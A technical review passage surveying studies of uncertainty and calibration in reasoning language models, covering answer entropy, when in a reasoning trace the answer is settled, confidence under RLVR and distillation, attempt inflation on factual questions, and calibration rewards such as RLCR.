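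These rankings are fragile because the study has one run per method and one model family, and each yearly AIME competition has 30 questions, so a single question moves that benchmark by 3.3 points. Total entropy was also informative in at least one case. GTPO, another variant, drove entropy close to zero early in training, and it had the lowest pass@64 and retained the fewest strategies at both model sizes. The data therefore support the claim that moderate differences in entropy don't rank models better than they support any claim that entropy is uninformative at the extremes.

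For the question of firmness, even the strategy count is one step removed. On a maths problem with a single right answer, all the valid strategies end in the same place, so losing some of them leaves the answer distribution untouched. For such a problem, the same kind of decomposition gives

H(answer) = h(p) + (1 − p) × H(which wrong answer)

In the earlier example of a model that answers B, C, A and D with probabilities of 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%, where B is correct, this comes to 0.88 + 0.3 × 1.25 ≈ 1.26 bits, as before. The total depends only on the split between right and wrong answers and the spread among the wrong ones. A study of firmness needs a number for each, and a log of token entropy doesn't contain either.

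### Rewarding a set of answers

The standard reward for a single answer is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. This favours concentrating on one answer, even when a question has no single best answer or doesn't contain enough information to determine it. Suppose that a patient's symptoms fit one disease with a probability of 60% and another with 40%. A model that names the diseases in those proportions is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while a model that always names the more likely one is right 60% of the time. Training therefore pushes towards always naming the more likely disease, even though answering in proportion reflects the real uncertainty.

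Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, changed the reward instead of trying to protect entropy. Their model writes several different answers at the end of one trace and earns a point for each correct one. In a variant, it also gives a confidence for each answer and loses reward according to the Brier score, though how closely trained confidence matches accuracy is a separate question. They trained Qwen3-8B with this method and with ordinary RLVR, then compared the two on medical cases with several plausible diagnoses, trivia questions with some necessary paragraphs removed, and short programming tasks.

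Unlike most of the work above, the study counted final answers. In 30 diagnoses per case, the model trained on sets gave about 8 different ones and the ordinary model about 4. When each model gave three diagnoses, 79% were correct for the model trained on sets and 62% for the ordinary model, so the extra variety was not noise. But the first diagnosis listed by the model trained on sets was correct 42% of the time, compared with 50% for a single answer from the ordinary model. On the programming tasks, accuracy on the first answer instead rose from 29% to 49%.

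Puri and colleagues also asked the ordinary RLVR model for three diagnoses at once, which it had not been trained to give. Nearly all its diagnoses were then distinct, and 67% were correct, slightly more than when it answered three separate times. The model could therefore still produce at least some of the alternatives that repeated sampling missed, although RLVR had made it unlikely to offer them unless asked for several.

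The result also shows that dispersion is a limited measure of uncertainty. A model trained on sets of answers could list tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30% every time it sees the same patient. Its output would have zero entropy across runs, even though each list would express uncertainty about the diagnosis.

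## When in the reasoning the answer is settled

The answer distribution shows how a model's answers vary over many runs, but not when the answer is settled in any one run. A model that ends 70% of its traces in B may favour B before it writes a word. Or it may start with no preference and reach B only through a step near the end, in which case the conclusion is only as firm as the reasoning behind it. Researchers try to distinguish these cases by interrupting the model.

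### Confidence trajectories

Lewis-Lim and colleagues first let a model write its whole trace and recorded its final answer, A. They split the trace at its double line breaks into steps r₁ to r_N. Then they replayed it one step at a time, and after each step they appended a request for an answer and read the probability of A:

cᵢ = P(A | question, r₁, …, rᵢ)

The probability is computed with a softmax over the answer options alone, and c₀ is its value before any reasoning. The values from c₀ to c_N form the confidence trajectory, where "confidence" again means an internal probability.

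Suppose that a model chooses B from four options. If the probability of B over the trace is 0.90, 0.91, 0.90 and then 0.95, the model favoured B from the start and the trace added almost nothing. If it is 0.25, 0.27, 0.24 and then 0.96, the model had no preference until the last step. Both trajectories end high because they track the answer that the model went on to give. A rise is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the useful information is where the trajectory starts and when it climbs.

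The starting value measures what the model would answer if it had to stop before reasoning, which may differ from what it will answer after reasoning. The two match only if the model's answer probabilities before reasoning equal its final answer probabilities averaged over all the traces it might write, and ordinary training does not enforce this.

### Sixty-five per cent against twenty-five

Lewis-Lim and colleagues ran their eight models on five multiple-choice datasets: CSQA (commonsense questions), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that combine several facts), MuSR (puzzles set in short stories), LSAT (the American law-school admission test) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They mostly chose tasks where earlier work had found that reasoning helped little.

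On average, the distilled models ended with a different answer from their initial one in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for the instruct models and 24% for QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, the two reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. When those two reasoning models changed an answer, they were more likely than the instruct models to be correcting a mistake.

The team also measured the entropy of the answer probabilities before any reasoning, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means an even spread over the options.

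| Dataset | Distilled | Instruct | Trained with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| GPQA | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| LSAT | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| MuSR | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| StrategyQA | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.72 |

The distilled models start with the most entropy on every dataset except StrategyQA, where the models trained with reinforcement learning do. The standard deviations run from 0.18 to 0.35, so the groups overlap a good deal. On StrategyQA, the reinforcement-learning models' initial answers were right 71% to 73% of the time, while the distilled models' were right 47% or 48% of the time, no better than chance. An entropy of 0.46 on a yes-or-no question corresponds to a split of about 90/10, so the distilled models were leaning quite heavily towards answers they had no good grounds for.

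As the reasoning trace progressed, the probability of the final answer stayed mostly flat in the instruct models and often in Qwen3-32B, with GPQA as the main exception. It rose clearly in the distilled models, often in a sharp jump near the end and frequently on the last step. The team rescaled traces of different lengths to a common length and averaged them. If the jumps came at scattered positions, the average would rise gradually, so a sharp rise suggests that many traces jump at about the same relative point near the end.

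Sharp jumps in confidence are common in other reasoning models too. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) interrupted gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B after every sentence of their reasoning on maths, logic and science problems. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest gain in confidence from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The jump often came 13% to 23% of the way through the trace in Gemma, and 43% to 68% of the way through in gpt-oss. The team excluded traces where the model was already right without reasoning or gained less than 0.5 in confidence, so these positions apply only to questions where reasoning mattered.

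To test whether the text after the jump mattered less, Scalena and colleagues altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss's traces on competition maths. With 20% changed, the model kept its answer in 95% of runs when the changes came after the jump and in 61% when they came before it. The model often went on rechecking its answer after the jump, with almost no effect on it. The R1 distilled models therefore seem to jump unusually late, although the two studies used different questions.

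### Do distilled models hold nothing until they have reasoned?

The smaller distilled models, at least, seem to have no conclusion to hold until their traces produce one. Before reasoning, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 20% on CSQA, which is chance level for questions with five options.

But if the initial answer is a guess, the 65% change rate isn't evidence that models change their minds. A random first answer differs from any given final answer 80% of the time with five options and 50% of the time with two, so an average of 65% is about what we would expect if models guessed first and decided later.

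The 32B models again allow a fairer comparison. The table gives their accuracy in per cent before and after reasoning.

| Task | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 87 → 86 | 84 → 87 | 19 → 86 |
| StrategyQA | 69 → 78 | 73 → 81 | 47 → 78 |
| LSAT reading comprehension | 87 → 82 | 85 → 90 | 86 → 86 |
| LSAT logical reasoning | 85 → 83 | 86 → 92 | 79 → 85 |
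| LSAT analytical reasoning | 34 → 36 | 40 → 93 | 37 → 80 |
| GPQA | 36 → 47 | 40 → 64 | 38 → 61 |

The distilled model scores 86% on LSAT reading comprehension without any reasoning, and reasoning does not improve its score, so it must have settled on many answers before it starts reasoning. On six of the nine tasks (counting the three parts of LSAT and the three of MuSR separately), its accuracy before reasoning is within seven points of both other models. It falls far behind only on CSQA, StrategyQA and one MuSR puzzle type.

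Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain the 19% on CSQA, since the instruct model, trained from the same base model, gets 87%. It is also odd for a model to fail at everyday questions while doing well on a law exam. The low score probably comes from something other than the lack of a conclusion, most likely the way the model was asked.

### The format objection

DeepSeek fine-tuned the distilled models on complete traces followed by answers. A trace that is cut short and followed by a demand for an answer letter is therefore unfamiliar text, and the model's reply may be a poor guide to what it has worked out. There are two ways to test this. If it is true, a different method of reading the model's answer should find it earlier than the forced reply does, and distilled models with practice in answering directly should give good early answers. We should also see a jump at the end, when the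 trace states the answer and the model can copy it, but a model that really decided late would show the same jump.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of the first prediction. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to predict its eventual answer from any portion of the trace. They compared the probes with forced answers on MMLU-Redux, a broad set of exam questions. In the 1.5B and 7B distilled models, the probes were more accurate throughout. In the 14B and 32B models, the two methods were about equal in the first half of the trace, but in the second half the forced answers became less accurate as the probes improved. It would be strange for a model to lose its answer just before giving it, and the researchers suggest that a forced answer at that stage may depend too much on whatever the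 model is working through at the time. They suspect that the smaller models' forced answers were weak because the prompt, which ends the thinking abruptly, was unfamiliar.

Even with probes, the answer became detectable only late in some models. In the distilled 7B, 14B and 32B models, probe accuracy stayed flat for much of the trace and rose late, whereas in the full 671B R1 it was high almost from the start. R1 is also much larger than the distilled models, so this comparison can't separate the effect of distillation from that of size. Most of the probes Boppana and colleagues trained for the 14B and 32B models failed, so better probes might find the answer earlier. The successful 32B probes could already extract information about the final answer before the reasoning began.

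The Qwen3 family is useful for testing the second prediction because its smaller models are distilled and have also learned to reply directly after an empty thinking block. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the 4B, 8B, 14B and 30B-A3B sizes along with gpt-oss-20b. They stopped the trace after each sentence, closed the thinking block properly and asked for the answer. On multiple-choice questions, the forced answer never changed in 50% to 68% of cases. In the R1 distilled models, the first answer matched the last in only 35% of cases, even though a match allows the answer to change in between.

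The two studies used different questions, and the type of task has a large effect on the results. On maths problems with numerical answers, Datta and colleagues found that the answer stayed the same in only 8% to 31% of cases. Even so, four distilled models often have their answer from the start, which is good evidence that distillation alone does not make a model settle on its answer late.

The R1 models seem to fail because they must answer immediately, not because the thinking block is closed early. *AdaptThink (2025)* reports that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B does well on simpler problems when given an empty thinking block. But the model then writes out a solution after the block, so it still reasons before answering.

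### The preference-training objection

Lewis-Lim and colleagues offer another possible explanation for why the distilled models settle later, which is that they had no preference training. Their training therefore put less pressure on the traces to be pleasing to a reader, and the traces may serve mainly to work out the answer. If so, adding preference training to an R1 distilled model should make it settle earlier, and an instruct model without preference training should settle later than one with it. None of the studies discussed here tested either prediction.

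The smaller Qwen3 models are weak evidence against this explanation, because they settle on an answer early for many questions even though the Qwen Team describes no preference training for them. But their teachers had preference training, and on-policy distillation trains students to match their teachers' token probabilities, so the students could have inherited the effects of that training. The format objection has stronger support for now.

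### Comparisons within one model family

Researchers can avoid the format problem by not prompting the model for an early answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state at the end of a step into token probabilities. They compared Qwen2.5 instruct models with R1 distilled models at 7B, 14B and 32B, and measured the share of steps at which the internal answer and the written trace matched on whether the model had reached the answer.

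The distilled model's share was 0.5 points lower at 7B, 5.6 points higher at 14B and 10.6 points lower at 32B, though the 32B difference shrinks to 1.2 points without one benchmark. On this measure, distillation has no consistent effect on timing. It did change the kind of mismatch at 32B, where the share of mismatches that came from continuing to write after the internal answer had stabilised fell from 57.6% to 37.4%. This is consistent with a model that works out more of its answer as it writes, although in one planning problem the 32B distilled model had its answer internally by the first step.

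The logit lens comparison tracks only the probability of the correct answer, so it would miss cases where a model settles early on a wrong one. *The Image Still Has a Say (2026)* found that in 33.8% of the reasoning errors of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, the wrong option was already ahead by the midpoint of the trace and stayed ahead.

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning (2026)* tracked the probability of the model's own eventual answer, right or wrong, on medical exam questions. That probability was not high before the trace began, as it would have been if distillation had taught the model to pick an option and then justify it. Explicit corrections also rose slightly, from 6.8% to 8.2% of steps. These results support the direction of Lewis-Lim and colleagues' finding, but both studies rely on cutting traces short.

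Distillation can also make a model settle earlier. *General Decision Models (2026)* describes a form of self-distillation in which a model that has to answer immediately learns from the same model answering after it has reasoned. Training moves the student's probabilities for its first answer token towards those the teacher reaches at the end of its trace. The target is the full distribution, so if the teacher ends at 60/40, the student can learn that split. How early a model settles therefore depends on what the student has to imitate, and R1's students had to imitate long traces.

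### When the trace removes the uncertainty from the answer

Once a trace has settled the answer, the probabilities at the answer itself may carry no trace of earlier doubt. An identity shows where the uncertainty goes:

H(answer) = average H(answer | trace) + I(answer; trace)

The last term, the mutual information, measures how much the trace determines the answer. Suppose a model ends half its traces in "yes" and half in "no", and is certain at the end of each. Its answers have one bit of entropy over many runs, but the entropy at the end of any single run is zero, so all the uncertainty is in which trace the model writes.

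Singal (2026), in *When Thinking Hurts*, tested this by asking vision-language models 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. Singal computed the average token entropy of the answer and of the trace, and measured how well each separated false "yes" answers from correct ones.

| Model | AUROC of answer entropy | AUROC of trace entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.899 | no trace |
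| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.492 | 0.647 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 0.716 | 0.759 |
| InternVL3-8B, answers with a trace | 0.602 | 0.608 |

In the Qwen thinking model, answer entropy was no better than chance at identifying errors, but trace entropy was still somewhat useful. Singal concludes that the model had fixed its answer before it reached the answer token. In GLM, answer entropy remained useful. InternVL3 wrote a trace for only half the questions, and its answer entropy scored 0.675 over the full set. On the questions with a trace, answer entropy and trace entropy performed almost equally well, but that comparison includes only 17 false positives. Singal attributes the differences between model families to their training recipes, which the study did not vary.

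The Qwen result is weaker evidence than the drop from 0.899 to 0.492 suggests. The thinking model produced only 34 false positives, so each of its AUROCs has a standard error of roughly 0.05. It also failed to give a clear answer to 22% of the questions, while the instruct model answered all of them. If its answer entropy would have been high on those questions, leaving them out would weaken the measure. On a harder benchmark of illusions, charts and edited images, the same thinking model's answer entropy had a higher AUROC of 0.662, compared with 0.764 for the trace.

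Singal also used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token, so each question produced a single trace. The study shows that one run can hide a model's uncertainty, but it doesn't measure how much the answers would vary across many sampled runs. Singal calls sampling the most useful remaining experiment.

A small experiment in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) shows how a model's own text can produce this certainty. Vision-language models reasoned and answered repeatedly, with all their earlier reasoning and answers in context. After one round, the probability of the answer rose to almost 100%, but accuracy did not improve. A high probability at the end of a trace can therefore reflect consistency with what the model has just written, whether or not that text is well grounded.

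### Steadily falling entropy

Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, measured how much a model's answers vary as its reasoning proceeds. The study reproduces a method that Zhao proposed earlier in 2026, and Cochran registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before the main runs. At each reasoning step, the model writes five short continuations, and a program extracts an answer from each and computes the entropy of the five answers. Entropy counts as steadily falling if it never rises by more than 0.01 from one step to the next.

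Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the anchor model that Zhao also used, met this condition on 56.3% of the school maths problems in GSM8K. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B met it on 1.3%, or 17 of 1,319. On MATH-500, a harder set, the figures were 14.6% and 0.6%. If these figures are taken at face value, the distilled model almost never closes in on an answer without wavering.

Cochran points out that longer traces have more chances to fail. On GSM8K, the median was 5 measurements per trace for the anchor and 8 for the distilled model, which allows 4 and 7 possible rises. As a rough check, suppose the anchor avoids a rise with the same probability s at every step. Then s⁴ = 0.563, so s is about 0.87, and the pass rate over seven steps would be about 37%. The extra steps alone account for a good part of the gap, but they don't explain a pass rate as low as the distilled model's 1.3%.

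The length of the text probably matters more. Each continuation stops after 150 tokens, and on GSM8K the program takes the last number in it as the answer. A model that reasons at length may still be calculating at that point. Five continuations that stop at different intermediate results would count as five different answers, even if all five would have reached the same final answer.

The distilled model's measured accuracy of 34% is also far below what it normally achieves on such problems. Cochran attributes this to a 600-token limit on the main trace. But in a preliminary sample of 50 problems, fewer than one in five of the model's GSM8K traces exceeded that limit, so the short continuations are probably part of the reason.

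Sampling noise creates more false rises. If a model's probability of answering B stays at 90%, all five continuations agree 59% of the time. The chance that one set of five agrees and the next does not is 0.59 × 0.41, or 24%, so the measured entropy rises from zero at about one step in four even though the model's preference hasn't changed. A long trace with a stable but imperfect preference will nearly always fail the test.

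The number of rises still predicted errors in the distilled model, so the measurements contain some real signal. But Cochran tested only one distilled model and does not claim that the result holds for others. Letting every continuation run until it reaches an answer would show how much of the wavering is real.

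## Whether confidence still matches correctness

Confidence is useful if it is higher when the model is right. The best evidence on how training affects this comes from the matched comparison of imitation, RLVR and on-policy distillation by Li and colleagues. The teacher for both kinds of distillation was R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and the RLVR version used GRPO. The confidence score at each token is

c = −(1/k) Σ log p(v)

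where the sum runs over the k = 20 most likely next tokens. The score measures concentration, so a score of 7, say, doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right. The study can therefore test whether confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, but not whether it equals the share of answers that are correct.

### Before the model starts reasoning

Confidence before reasoning is the score at the first token of the response. A problem counts as solved if the most common answer across many sampled traces is right. AUROC is the chance that a solved problem has a higher score than an unsolved one. The table also gives results for confidence after reasoning, discussed below.

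| Training | AUROC before reasoning, average of four benchmarks | AUROC before reasoning, MATH-500 | Accuracy when all traces vote (%) | Accuracy when the most confident 10% vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.594 | 0.613 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| Imitation | 0.526 | 0.580 | 59.8 | 54.4 |
| RLVR | 0.320 | 0.255 | 57.4 | 62.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 0.734 | 58.5 | 53.5 |

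The MATH-500 results deserve the most weight because that set has 500 problems, far more than the AIME sets. On-policy distillation made the first-token score more useful on MATH-500. Imitation made no clear difference, since a gap of 0.03 could be due to chance.

RLVR reversed the ranking. An AUROC of 0.255 means that when a solved problem was compared with an unsolved one, the unsolved problem had the higher score about three times in four. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.745, slightly better than on-policy distillation's. The RLVR model was below 0.5 on all four benchmarks, so its first token does carry information about difficulty, but in the reverse direction. Li and colleagues conclude that RLVR leaves the model less able to assess difficulty before it starts. The reversal is unlikely to be noise, but it is also consistent with the score measuring something other than a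 belief about the problem.

The first token of a solution is often a word such as "To" or "First", and the score measures how predictable that word is. If the most likely opening has a probability of 90% and the next nineteen share the rest equally, the score is 5.0. It rises to 7.2 if the most likely opening has a probability of 99%. A model that has learned to open nearly every solution the same way will score highly whether or not it can solve the problem. Differences in score between problems may then reflect which kinds of question trigger the standard opening. Asking the model for its chance of success before it reasons would be a more direct test. The ranking of the three methods may not hold outside mathematics.

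### During and after reasoning

To test confidence during reasoning, the team averaged the score over a sliding window, stopped any trace whose average fell below a threshold, and measured accuracy on the rest. If low confidence is a sign of bad reasoning, accuracy should rise, and it did for all three methods. With the threshold set to keep 30% of the tokens, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 18.8% to 26.9% for imitation, from 20.8% to 26.5% for on-policy distillation and from 21.6% to 22.9% for RLVR. Li and colleagues conclude that imitation gives the best signal for stopping early. On MATH-500, however, on-policy distillation gained more than imitation (6.6 points versus 4.6).

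Confidence after reasoning was measured by averaging the score over each complete trace. Restricting the vote from all 256 sampled traces per problem to the most confident 10% raised the RLVR model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% and lowered the other two models' accuracy by about 5 points each. About half of the RLVR gain comes from the 2025 AIME, where accuracy rose by 11.4 points, or three or four problems. On MATH-500, the gain was 3.5 points.

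The result for imitation is puzzling because its correct traces had higher average confidence than its wrong ones for most of their length. Part of the explanation may be that these averages pool traces from different problems. Correct traces come mostly from easy problems, on which the model may be confident in every trace, right or wrong. That would produce a gap in the pooled averages even if confidence did not distinguish right from wrong answers to the same problem, and the vote depends entirely on that distinction.

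### Why wrong traces can end up more confident

In the on-policy distilled model, average confidence was higher for correct traces at first, but the averages crossed about 60% of the way through, and confidence was higher for wrong traces by the end. The same pattern appeared on the other benchmarks. Anyone who judges this model by its token probabilities near the final answer will therefore tend to trust the wrong traces. In the RLVR models that Yu and colleagues examined, by contrast, failed attempts had higher token entropy, meaning lower confidence.

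Scoring only the first 60% of each trace raised the filtered vote's accuracy from 53.5% to 55.0%, still below the 58.5% from counting every trace. The late inversion therefore explains only part of the filter's failure.

Li and colleagues did not test what causes the inversion, but one possible cause is the training signal. After the student makes a wrong step, the teacher may still assign high probability to a particular continuation, and the student learns to match that confidence. This signal does not penalize a wrong final answer, whereas RLVR makes the whole failed trace less probable.

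Repetition is another possible cause. A model that is stuck on a hard problem may repeat itself, and because repeated text is easy to predict, the model's token confidence is high. Some of these traces would reach the 32,768-token limit without an answer and count as wrong. Leaving out traces that loop or reach the limit would show whether repetition is responsible.

### Does RLVR make calibration worse?

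In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on maths problems, with its thinking mode off. Their main evidence that this harmed calibration is a rise in positive calibration error from 0.312 to 0.362. This measure resembles expected calibration error but includes only the bins where average confidence exceeds accuracy. They introduced it because a rise in accuracy alone can lower expected calibration error.

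The full results, averaged over five maths benchmarks, are more mixed:

| Measure | Token confidence, before → after | Stated confidence, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 49.0 → 60.4 | 46.4 → 57.4 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.435 → 0.372 |
| Positive calibration error | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.426 → 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.796 → 0.749 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

Three of the four calibration errors fell after training. The fourth, positive calibration error, rose, but it is hard to interpret. Under the published formula, it cannot exceed expected calibration error because it adds up only some of the same terms, yet after training it is 0.362 and expected calibration error is 0.248. Ma and colleagues may have averaged over only the answers in the overconfident bins, which would explain the figures. If so, the average overstatement in those bins grew from 31 to 36 points,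 but the measure doesn't show how many answers the bins contained.

Token confidence has a similar problem. The published formula multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. A response of 500 tokens at 98% each would have a confidence of about 0.00004, but the reported average rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. The figures must therefore be some kind of average per token. Such an average is high for almost any fluent text, so it will exceed accuracy on hard problems regardless of the model's grounds for its answer. Its rise shows that the text became more predictable, as expected from the sharpening that RLVR causes.

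The fall in AUROC is stronger evidence of harm because it appears in both kinds of confidence and doesn't depend on their scale. After training, a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The model's average stated confidence came closer to its accuracy because accuracy rose, but its stated confidence became less useful for deciding which answers to trust.

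Ma and colleagues also argue that RLVR has to produce overconfidence, because the best policy under a correctness reward puts all its probability on one correct trace. Their detailed proof establishes only the weaker claim that any distribution over correct traces earns the maximum reward. A model that produces only correct traces for a question would also be justified in its certainty about that question, so overconfidence has to come from sharpening on other questions.

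### Answering questions the model used to decline

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) measured this along with stated confidence in 14B and 32B models. At each size, they compared a Qwen2.5 instruct model, the R1 distilled model, and a model that another developer had made by further training the distilled one with reinforcement learning. Comparing the distilled model with the reinforcement learning model is close to a matched comparison, except that the developers chose different training data. The instruct and distilled models also differ in preference training.

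On the AIME, expected calibration error at 14B fell from 0.760 in the instruct model to 0.342 in the distilled model and 0.222 after reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 11% to 47% and then 58%. If the models are overconfident in every bin, their average stated confidence equals accuracy plus calibration error, or about 87%, 81% and 80%. On that assumption, most of the improvement came from higher accuracy, since confidence fell by only about 7 points.

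Calibration got worse where accuracy didn't rise. On short factual questions that every model of the same size attempted, the 32B instruct and distilled models were both right about 17% of the time, but the calibration error was 0.591 for the instruct model and 0.640 for the distilled one. Reinforcement learning brought it back down to 0.600.

The number of factual questions that the models declined changed far more:

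| Size | Instruct | Distilled | Reinforcement learning after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| 32B | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |

The distilled models were nearly always wrong on the extra questions they attempted. The 14B model got 2.4% of them right and the 32B model 3.7%. The calibration error was about 0.72 for both, which implies an average stated confidence of about 75% in these answers.

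Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, call this "attempt inflation" and discuss it as a cost of RLVR, though they note that other training can cause it too. Their table repeats the counts from Zeng and colleagues, so it isn't separate evidence. The counts suggest that distillation was the main cause, because reinforcement learning changed them very little afterward, although few refusals were left for it to remove.

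The best evidence here that reinforcement learning weakens the match between confidence and correctness is that DeepSeek-V3 declined 480 questions, while R1 declined only 81. But R1 was also fine-tuned on reasoning traces, and it got 11.4% of the extra questions it answered right, several times the rate of the smaller models.

Both kinds of training encourage a model to guess. Under a correctness reward, a guess with a 3% chance of being right earns 0.03 on average, while declining earns nothing. For the R1 distilled models, DeepSeek's filter would have removed any reasoning traces that ended without an answer. The instruct models' alignment training may also have taught them to decline, in which case part of the gap exists because the distilled models never learned to do so.

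### Does longer reasoning improve calibration?

Longer reasoning could reveal a mistake and lower the model's confidence, or it could add more and more justification for a wrong answer. Published results seem to support both possibilities.

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. Each model chose one of ten confidence bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model had a better calibration error, Brier score and AUROC. However, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B have identical figures on every dataset, probably because of a copying error, so the study seems to contain 30 distinct sets of results for reasoning models. Most of the model pairs also differ in more than their reasoning training.

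Better accuracy does not explain the distilled model's better calibration. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was right 73% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 72%, but their calibration errors were 0.042 and 0.129 respectively. For more than 80% of the questions, the instruct model chose one of two confidence bands, centred on 85% and 95%. The distilled model used a wider range, though it rarely went below 55%.

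Three further experiments suggest that the form of the reasoning is important:

- When Yoon and colleagues stopped the traces at successive points and asked for an answer and a confidence, the reasoning models' calibration improved steadily along the trace. The non-reasoning models showed no such trend.
- They had GPT-4.1 rewrite the distilled model's traces without the detours and rejected alternatives. Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 73%, but calibration error rose from 0.042 to 0.161.
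- They gave non-reasoning models three of the distilled model's traces as examples to follow. Calibration improved in all three models tested, and in GLM-4-32B the error on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029.

The last result shows that a model can gain much of the benefit without any reasoning training. But making the model reason longer, by adding "Wait" at the end of a trace, did not consistently improve calibration.

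Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that more reasoning increased Gemini 2.5 Flash's overconfidence. They gave the model 300 statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports and asked it to guess whether scientists had labelled their confidence in each as low, medium, high or very high. As the model's thinking budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens, its average overestimate of the scientists' confidence grew from 6% to 21.3%. On a similar task about causes of cancer, the overestimate grew from 15.6% to 35.6% as the budget rose to 320 tokens.

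This is a different kind of overconfidence. A model that guesses "very high" for a statement labelled "medium" has overestimated the scientific evidence, but it may be unsure of its guess. Lacombe and colleagues didn't measure the model's confidence in its own answers, so their result doesn't contradict the 33 comparisons. The harm to accuracy was also uneven. On the climate statements, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a small token budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget of 24,576.

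In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions and asked for its confidence in its own answers. The instructions ranged from answering directly to exploring several approaches. Overconfidence mostly fell with more reasoning. From the least reasoning to the most, accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, and the gap between average confidence and accuracy fell from 49 points to 25. They nonetheless conclude that reasoning can induce overconfidence.

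The study's argument relies on expected calibration error, which rose from 0.044 without reasoning to 0.104 with a little reasoning, then fell to 0.015 with the most. These figures can't be right, because expected calibration error is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and that gap was 0.49. Only 42% of the responses in the study were usable, and the model had no special reasoning training, so the study is weak evidence about reasoning models either way.

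### Task, wording or model?

The disagreement between Zeng and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues is more useful, because both compared R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on factual questions. The distilled model was better calibrated on TriviaQA and NonambigQA but worse on SimpleQA and FreshQA. Since both studies used the same models, the difference must come from the questions or from how the researchers asked the models for their confidence.

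Question difficulty probably explains much of the difference in calibration. A model that rarely states confidence below 55% can be well calibrated on TriviaQA, where it is right 73% of the time, but not on SimpleQA, where it is right 7% of the time. Across the two studies, the distilled model's calibration error rises as its accuracy falls, from 0.042 on TriviaQA to 0.195 on NonambigQA, where it was right about half the time, and 0.702 on SimpleQA.

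How a model is asked for its confidence also has a large effect on its calibration error. In their main experiment, Zeng and colleagues asked for the answer and a confidence percentage together. In a variant, they asked for the answer first and for the confidence in a second message. On the AIME, this reduced the 32B instruct model's calibration error from 0.752 to 0.289 and the distilled model's from 0.240 to 0.193, so the distilled model's advantage shrank from 0.51 to 0.10. But the same variant raised R1's error on SimpleQA from 0.324 to 0.551.

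Zeng and colleagues found that longer traces went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence. We would expect this if hard questions lead to long traces, so it doesn't show how making a model reason longer about the same question would affect either. There is fairly good evidence that reasoning before stating a confidence helps on questions of moderate difficulty. There is no good evidence yet that a larger reasoning budget makes models more overconfident in their own answers.

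### Rewarding accurate confidence

A method called RLCR, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, which Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025, makes the RLVR reward depend on stated confidence by subtracting a Brier penalty:

reward = r − (c − r)²

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

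p − [p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²]

One possible reward gives a model 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared difference between that score and the model's stated confidence, c. If the model's chance of being right is p, the derivative of the average reward with respect to c is 2(p − c), so the average reward is highest when c equals p. For example, if the model has a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 gives an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24 and an average reward of 0.36. Stating 1.0 gives an average penalty of 0.40 and an average reward of 0.20. A reward based only on correctness would average 0.60 in both cases.

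The correctness term is also necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. With both terms, a model that states its true probability p of being right scores p² on average, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

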